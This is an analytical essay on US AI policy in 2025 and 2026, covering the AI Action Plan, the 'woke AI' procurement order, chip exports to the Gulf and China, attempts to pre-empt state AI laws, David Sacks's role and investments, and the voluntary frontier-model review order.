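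Much of the innovation pillar is about removing rules. OMB would work with every agency to find and repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI. Officials would also review every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, opened under Biden, and try to change past settlements that burdened AI companies.

The AI Action Plan's most disputed recommendation was that agencies with discretionary AI funding consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. The plan also said that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but it offered no test for distinguishing them from burdensome ones.

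Earlier that month Congress had dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Vivek Chilukuri, one of the experts who annotated the plan for CNAS, a Washington research institute, in *Noteworthy* (2025), thought the administration was now using federal money to seek a similar effect. He thought the strength of that effect would depend on how broadly officials read "AI-related". Ball told Frazier and colleagues that the passage was narrower than it looked. Ball had in mind the most heavily regulatory state bills, not laws on matters such as deepfakes.

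In the same pillar, the AI Action Plan supports open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It argues that start-ups can use such models without depending on one supplier, that organisations with sensitive data can avoid sending it to an outside company, and that academics need access to the weights for their experiments. It also expresses hope that American open models will become a world standard. According to Caleb Withers, another of the CNAS experts, Chinese open models were ahead at the time.

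The plan offered modest practical help for open models. The government would encourage a market in which researchers and start-ups could buy computing power without long contracts, expand an existing programme that gives academics access to computers and models, and promote open models to small businesses. Developers would still decide whether to release their weights. Withers pointed out that a 2024 report from Biden's Commerce Department had recognised many of the same benefits, although it did not rule out later restrictions. That report is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's account of Biden officials ready to classify AI mathematics.

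The infrastructure pillar is mostly about building data centres faster. Federal law requires an environmental review of many projects that need federal approval. The AI Action Plan proposed new "categorical exclusions", which spare whole classes of projects from a full review because they normally do little harm. It also suggested exploring a single nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act and opening federal land to data centres and their power plants. For electricity, it called for preventing the early closure of existing power stations and connecting new sources, including nuclear and geothermal plants, more quickly. Ball admitted that the section on the grid was vaguer than the rest because the ideas were not ready.

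Under the international pillar of the AI Action Plan, the Commerce Department would help groups of companies sell complete AI systems, from chips to applications, to friendly countries. The plan also proposed tighter controls on rivals, including new export controls on components of chipmaking machines, and asked officials to explore using location checks on advanced chips to detect smuggling. The administration soon allowed chip sales to China, which looked inconsistent with these tighter controls.

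### Safety in the plan

The plan contains more about safety than Vance's Paris speech had suggested. Its introduction quotes his warning that heavy regulation would benefit incumbents, but a few paragraphs later the plan commits the government to preventing the theft and misuse of AI and to watching for "emerging and unforeseen risks".

They acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it risky to use AI where lives are at stake. They therefore proposed a research programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on three problems:

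- interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model
- control, or keeping a system within the limits its operators set
- robustness, or making a system work reliably even when someone tries to trick it.

CAISI would continue testing frontier models with their developers for the cyberattack and weapons risks that Lutnick had assigned to it in June. Vance had spoken in Paris of hostile governments misusing AI. The AI Action Plan recognised that the most capable American models might also create such dangers, and would probably do so first.

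The biosecurity section is the strictest. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and a careful supplier checks both the customer and whether the sequence could come from a dangerous organism. The Action Plan called for requiring every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers that make these checks, with enforcement instead of voluntary assurances. It also called for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. The Biden administration had introduced similar screening rules in 2024 as a result of Order 14110, which Trump later revoked, so the plan strengthened a policy that began with that order.

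The plan does not restore the duty to report large training runs. Companies would submit their models for testing voluntarily, and the plan sets no penalty for refusing. Its safety measures are research, government testing and conditions on public money, all of which an administration opposed to regulation could accept.

As one explanation for the choice of risks, Ball told Frazier and colleagues that he thought the Biden administration had used people worried about catastrophe as "useful idiots" for a political agenda. As a result, he said, any discussion of biological weapons came with one about misinformation or misgendering. The new plan kept the work on weapons but directed NIST to remove misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guidance on AI risk.

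### The order on "woke AI"

Conservative complaints about biased AI grew in February 2024, when Google released the image generator that produced the black George Washington Vance later mentioned in his Paris speech. *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2025) reports that Google quickly fixed the tool, but that Sacks, Musk, Andreessen, Vance and Republican lawmakers kept citing the case.

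Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* covers only the large language models that agencies buy. One of its two principles, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The other, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be nonpartisan and bars its developer from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

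A vendor has to accept these principles in its contract. If its model falls short, the vendor gets a reasonable time to fix the problem. If the agency then cancels the contract, it can charge the vendor for removing the system. Vendors can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before anyone uses it. They should not normally have to reveal the model's weights. OMB had 120 days to write the detailed guidance and could make exceptions for national security systems.

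Neutrality is hard to define, partly because a model can lean one way without anyone intending it. It learns from human writing, and if one outlook is more common in the most useful text, the model may pick it up. For this reason, Withers thought it important that the plan refers to "top-down" bias, but an agency cannot easily tell from a slanted answer whether the developer chose the slant. Accuracy can also conflict with apparent balance. Withers gave the example of a model that advises on future weather and so has to draw on climate science, which some users will consider political.

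The order's wording makes the difficulty worse. The only "dogma" it names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and Sacks told reporters that "really DEI is the main one". Under DEI, the order lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers disagree about how much these concepts explain, but a model can hardly discuss the evidence without using the terms. According to Axios, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ideological ends. The group added that the Supreme Court does not let the government use a contract to control what a company says outside that contract.

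Ball replied that the order defines neither truth nor bias for all purposes, and mainly calls for companies to be open about the values they build in. The operative clauses support him because they direct OMB to avoid over-prescription and let vendors comply in different ways. One of Ball's interviewers, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, said the angry opening and the careful clauses seemed to have different authors. Even so, a company that might have to pay for the removal of its model has a reason to keep the model from giving answers that annoy officials.

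The second Trump administration would probably have attacked diversity programmes in AI even without Sacks and Krishnan, as it did in universities and the civil service. They seem to have influenced the policy's aim less than its method, which relies on disclosure and leaves private sales alone. The policy still went against Cato's free-market advice.

### The other two orders

The second order directed agencies to speed up permits for data centres, and directed the Interior and Energy Departments to offer suitable sites. It replaced Biden's January order on the same subject. Ball told Statecraft that he had wanted to emphasise federal land less than Biden did, because a lack of land was not holding projects up and voters might resent giving it to "distant billionaires in California". Both presidents wanted to build data centres faster, so this policy hardly depended on the tech right.

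The third order created the American AI Exports Program. The Commerce Department would invite proposals for packages that combine the different layers of an AI system and choose some as priorities. Priority packages would be eligible for federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk. The government was offering to help finance its technology industry's foreign sales, which is very different from cutting regulation. Some on the tech right were similarly happy for the state to fund science.

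### Was the plan an industry wish list?

O'Brien and Swenson used the word "wishlist" in their headline on the morning of the launch, before the text was out. The submissions from March make it possible to test the charge. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote the company's letter. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, summarised what Andreessen Horowitz wanted. (Jai Ramaswamy of that firm is not the Ramaswamy of DOGE.)

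| Request | Who made it | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rules in place of state rules on AI models | Both | Advice on funding and a review of state laws by the communications regulator, but no pre-emption |
| Exclusions from environmental review for AI infrastructure | OpenAI | New exclusions for data centres |
| Support for open models | Both | Endorsement and some practical help |
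| Federal tests of foreign models for back doors | OpenAI | A task for CAISI |
| Legal protection for training on copyrighted works | Both | Nothing |
| A looser version of Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports | OpenAI | Nothing, since Trump had scrapped the limits in May |

The companies got much of what they asked for. The plan did not pre-empt state law, partly because only Congress can do that, as Lehane conceded in a footnote. The clearest refusal was on copyright, which the plan does not mention, although Lehane had warned that without the right to train on protected works "the race for AI is effectively over". Trump did take the companies' side in his speech that day, saying that they could not be expected to pay for every article or book a model learns from.

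A request can match the plan's text without having caused it. Republicans had wanted faster environmental reviews for decades, and Trump had begun to change them before the plan appeared. The companies were also trying to please the administration. Lehane opened with a quotation from Order 14179, cited Vance's Paris speech and proposed "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute when the new administration's dislike of its predecessor was obvious. Some recommendations, such as location checks on chips and enforced DNA screening, look more like the work of security officials than of company lobbyists.

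The plan was therefore friendly to industry, but it did not simply copy industry's requests. Its support for open models is the most likely sign of the investors' influence, because Andreessen had advocated it and it benefits start-ups more than the largest companies. The Biden administration had already given open models some support, however.

### Reactions

On 22 July, the day before the launch, 95 groups signed a resolution calling for a "People's AI Action Plan". They included labour unions, parents' groups, environmental justice organisations and privacy advocates. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which helped lead the effort, expected the government's plan to come "straight from Big Tech's mouth". O'Brien and Swenson reported her prediction that officials would answer every question about jobs, air, water or children with "But what about China?" The groups had not yet seen the text,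 so they were objecting to the administration's general approach. The plan does address jobs, proposing retraining and a government centre to study AI's effect on work. It offers much less to people worried about pollution, and several of its proposals would weaken environmental review.

In *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz welcomed a shift from "pause AI" to "win the AI race" and praised the plan's emphasis on science and open source.

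Several groups that want more attention to AI risk also approved of parts of the plan. The Institute for Law & AI highlighted the passages on weapons risks, interpretability and CAISI's standards work. IAPS, an AI security research group, welcomed the interpretability programme and the proposal for high-security government data centres. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, found six areas where the plan would increase oversight or reduce risk. Ball had expected critics to call the plan reckless, and said the good reception made agencies more eager to take part.

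### What the government carried out

White House officials expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). The Energy Department named four of its sites for data centres the day after the launch. In September 2025 OSTP asked the public which federal rules were holding AI back, and CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including their repetition of Communist Party positions. In October the Commerce Department began asking companies how the export programme should work.

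In December the FTC cited the plan when it cancelled a 2024 settlement with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The same month OMB issued its guidance on "woke AI", three weeks late. The guidance is closer to Ball's account of the order than to what its critics feared, because vendors can satisfy much of it with documents such as usage policies and technical descriptions of their models. Agencies had until March 2026 to change their purchasing procedures.

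Other recommendations depended on agencies' staff and money. In January 2026 the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) called Kratsios to a hearing on possible obstacles to the plan and how Congress could help. The May 2026 testing agreements implemented one of the main safety recommendations, but CAISI later stopped publishing its evaluations, even though the plan had called for public reports on Chinese models.

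## Chip exports, state AI laws and Sacks's departure

As czar, Sacks campaigned mainly for selling more American AI chips abroad and for stopping states from regulating AI. Trump could change export policy largely by himself, because Congress has given presidents wide power over it, but he had no such power over state laws.

### Biden's limits on chip exports

Export controls are federal limits on selling sensitive goods abroad. Biden had used them since 2022 to keep the best AI chips from China. A week before leaving office, he extended them to most of the world with the AI diffusion rule, which sorted foreign countries into three groups:

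- Eighteen allies, such as Britain and Japan, could buy chips almost freely.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy advanced chips at all.
- Each remaining country, including India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states, could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027. Companies and governments that accepted strict security conditions could have more.

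Biden's officials wrote the rule to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries, and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries. Exporters would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would scrap the rule and write a replacement.

Sacks argued that the caps alienated friendly countries and drove them towards Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips. Nvidia and Oracle had also criticised the rule, and several Republican senators had asked Lutnick to withdraw it. A different Republican president would probably have repealed or rewritten it.

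### The Gulf agreements

The Commerce Department made its announcement on the day Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia. Sacks was there too and helped negotiate AI agreements with the Saudis and the United Arab Emirates. Humain, a Saudi state company, planned to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years. The Emirati company G42 would build a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, mostly for American cloud companies. The campus would draw 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the Emirates could import 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. Biden's basic cap would have allowed the country 50,000 over three years.

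China hawks, who want to keep advanced technology from Beijing, worried that chips would leak to China from the Gulf, and pointed out that G42 had once worked with Huawei. Sacks answered that a rack of AI servers weighs about two tonnes, so an inspector could simply visit the data centre and count the racks. Counting would reveal smuggling, but not a Chinese company renting the chips over the internet. To prevent that, the operator has to check who its customers are. The Commerce Department did not authorise G42 and Humain to buy advanced chips for themselves until November 2025, when it allowed each company up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's best.

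### Sales to China

Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within Biden's limits on China. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025. In July, after Huang had lobbied Trump in person, the administration reversed that decision, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell approved Chinese customers the H200, roughly six times as powerful as the H20, with the government taking 25%. Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, remained off limits.

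Sacks argues that selling China somewhat outdated chips would slow Huawei down without giving away the best American technology. He reasons that most AI programmers write for Nvidia's software, which does not run on Huawei's chips, so they tend to stay with Nvidia. If Huawei had the Chinese market to itself, he says, it could use the revenue and the programmers to build a complete rival system and sell it to the rest of the world.

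Hawks such as Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, thought selling American chips to China would help China more than it hurt Huawei. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, American chips add to the computing power Chinese companies have for training models rather than replacing Chinese chips. The hawks also expected Beijing to support Huawei whatever Washington did.

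They seem to have been right on that last point. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H20, and in December Sacks said that China was rejecting American chips because it wanted to be independent. His argument is therefore much stronger for India or the Gulf, whose governments are willing to depend on American suppliers, than for China. In June 2026 he told Fox Business that America was only six to nine months ahead of China (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). He was warning against overregulation, but a hawk could use the same figure to argue for restricting chip exports.

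An ordinary Republican administration would have been less likely to approve H200 sales to China. Trump's first administration had begun the campaign against Huawei, and in January 2026 the Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block such sales. Sacks's influence on the decision is less clear, because Huang had his own access to Trump, and Trump liked the idea of taking a share of the revenue.

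### The moratorium on state AI laws

Free-market Republicans wanted to limit state AI laws before Sacks took office. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a moratorium in 2024. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions. Senator Cruz rewrote the clause as a condition for receiving broadband money to fit the Senate's rules for budget bills, and Sacks publicly supported it.

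Supporters argued that a developer sells the same model in every state and cannot sensibly build fifty versions, so California, the largest market, might set rules for the whole country. This is a good argument about laws on how companies build and test models, but it is weaker for laws on election deepfakes or insurers' use of AI, because businesses already deal with different election and insurance rules in each state.

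The populist right opposed pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law, mainly because Congress had no national rules ready, so companies would have been left with almost no AI rules. Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley saw the clause as a gift to companies they already distrusted. Republican states also had their own laws to defend, such as Tennessee's protection of musicians against AI imitations of their voices. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted a federal law on children's online safety first. Seventeen Republican governors signed a letter against the clause.

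Blackburn agreed on a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. In November Republican leaders tried to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill and failed again.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December. In it he complained of "50 discordant" state standards but named only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force AI models to give false answers.

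A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Federal law overrides state law when Congress passes a statute, or when an agency makes a rule under power Congress has given it. This limit constrains each step in the order.

| Step | Limit without Congress |
|---|---|
| A Justice Department task force sues states over their AI laws | Judges decide, and there is no general federal AI statute for state laws to conflict with |
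| The Commerce Department denies some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws | It can impose only conditions that the broadband statute permits |
| Other agencies consider making grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such laws | This covers only grants over which agencies have discretion |
| The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard for models | Congress gave it power over communications, not clearly over AI |
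| The FTC explains when its ban on deception overrides state laws | A policy statement does not bind the courts |
| Sacks and Kratsios draft a bill | Congress has to pass it |

The task force could argue that state laws interfere with commerce between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork even though most of the affected farmers lived in other states. A free-speech challenge is more promising where a state forces a company to publish opinions about its own product. But even a weak lawsuit costs a state money, and uncertainty about federal funds may discourage legislators from passing a bill.

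Trump exempted state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI, but only from the bill that Sacks and Kratsios were to draft. His order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

The order shows Sacks's influence more clearly than most of the administration's documents. Trump gave Sacks's post a role in every step except the broadband notice. Cruz and many business groups would have supported any Republican president who wanted pre-emption, but a president without advisers like Sacks might well have given up after the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

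### Pre-emption after the order

By 29 November 2026 Congress had still not passed a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The FTC had 90 days to issue its policy statement but only asked for comments on a draft in July. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission had no authority to override state law.

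The administration did better in Colorado. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI both sued over the state's law, and on 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement built around notices to consumers. EPIC said the change removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure to change the law, but Polis had asked for changes since he signed it in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it.

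The White House published its three-page legislative framework on 20 March 2026. A speaker on a podcast by Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) described it as very broad pre-emption with very little federal policy. Sacks predicted in Bloomberg's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026) that Congress could pass a bipartisan bill within months.

The bill that emerged differed from the one he had wanted. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that proposed pre-empting state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. It would require large developers to publish information about their models, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents,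 with duties varying by the developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). States could not add new duties for developers in those areas, but could keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for businesses that use AI.

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January (Smith (2026), *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Trahan now wants "floor preemption", under which federal rules would replace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. That would give companies a national minimum, but not the single standard Sacks campaigned for.

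### The dispute with Anthropic

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Sacks answered on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

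Anthropic did oppose the moratorium and endorse SB 53, a California law of September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. But most state AI bills deal with subjects such as deepfakes, chatbots and discrimination, and Colorado passed its law without Anthropic leading the campaign. Amodei also pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. A company trying to crush start-ups would be unlikely to support that exemption. Anthropic may still gain if customers come to see it as the safe choice.

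The quarrel continued in August 2026, when Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in early 2026 for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

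### Sacks's investments

The White House gave Sacks two waivers from his duty to recuse himself from matters affecting his investments, one for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and a later one for AI. The law allows such a waiver only if an official finds that the person's remaining interests are too small to be likely to affect their work. Sacks and Craft Ventures had first sold more than $200 million in crypto-related investments, at least $85 million of it his own.

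In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held, directly or through funds, and judged that at least 449 were in companies with AI ties that his policies could help. It also found that his public filings did not give the value of his remaining stakes or the dates of his sales, so outsiders could not tell whether he had profited.

Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and said the reporters had spent months on accusations he had answered in detail. His spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics office's instructions on which AI investments to sell, and that government service had cost him money. The number 449 sounds worse than it is, because by 2025 almost every software start-up used AI, and a small stake in one of them gains little from a general policy such as pre-emption.

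The Times did not show that Sacks made any decision in order to enrich himself, and he already favoured light regulation before he joined the government. But conflict rules exist because outsiders cannot see a person's motives. Publishing the value of the investments he kept would have settled much of the argument. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) is harsher, arguing that he steered policy to benefit the industry. That is true of much of his policy, but an adviser with no investments could have held the same views.

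### Sacks and Krishnan leave

Sacks gave up the czar's post in late March 2026 and stayed on as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council's members include Andreessen, Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and David Friedberg, who hosts the All-In podcast with Sacks. Krishnan announced in June that he would leave at the end of the month, without giving a reason (Miami Herald's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position*). He planned to set up an outside institution to keep working on AI policy, according to The Next Web. Axios reported that a White House aide who had worked with Sacks and Krishnan was continuing their push for pre-emption.

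### The review of frontier models

Anthropic's Mythos model tested Sacks's approach that spring. Mythos was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that Anthropic gave it only to the government and a small group of companies, to help them repair their software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the government's response. The White House also stopped Anthropic from widening access, in effect creating an ad hoc licensing requirement for a single model.

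Officials spent weeks drafting an order under which developers could voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Sacks attended briefings on the draft and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it, but on 21 May, with executives already travelling to the signing ceremony, he telephoned Trump to object. Musk and Zuckerberg made similar calls. Trump postponed the signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

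Sacks feared that voluntary review would become a licence in practice, because companies might not dare to release a model before officials had finished reviewing it. He also feared that a later president could make review compulsory. The populist right wanted it to be compulsory. That week Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists had asked Trump in an open letter to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, 79% of Republican voters supported testing.

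Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. It shortened the review by two-thirds, to 30 days (Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026)), and ruled out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence (UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence*). Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the postponed draft "nearly identical". That is fair for the general design, but the shorter review matters to testers, who need weeks to learn what a new model can do.

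This is the best-documented case of Sacks and his allies changing a decision, and by then he no longer held the czar's post. They did not get everything they wanted, because the government now had a formal review that Sacks had never proposed. In August the White House discussed with the companies its rules for vetting models but refused to publish them (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

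### The "hoax" and the new czar

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). On 14 September, Trump called Huang during an interview at the All-In Summit and dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax", and the audience loudly approved (Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*).

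Amodei had called for companies to slow down, and wanted an antitrust waiver so that they could discuss it. Sacks replied that they were free to slow down and should stop asking for permission to "form a cartel", Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). Sacks thought the threat of lawsuits over unsafe products would discipline companies better than an approval process. He had only told them that the choice to slow down was theirs, though NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) described him as backing a slowdown.

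On the day of Trump's call, Sacks also told Bloomberg that he could accept transparency and audit standards if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies, according to a summary of the interview on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). Transparency and audits are two of the main requirements in the FRONTIER Act. Sacks had moved some way from his earlier campaign against state rules, though he may have found such standards easier to accept in a federal law that limits what states can add.

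At the end of September several AI companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House that provides for internal and external reviews of their work. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the new AI czar and head of a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Trump passed over Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor and All-In host whose name had circulated for the job. Clayton calls AI a national security issue, but like Sacks he opposes a pause, arguing that other countries would carry on. The force's other members include Kupor, formerly of Andreessen Horowitz, and Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who is now the Pentagon's head of research.
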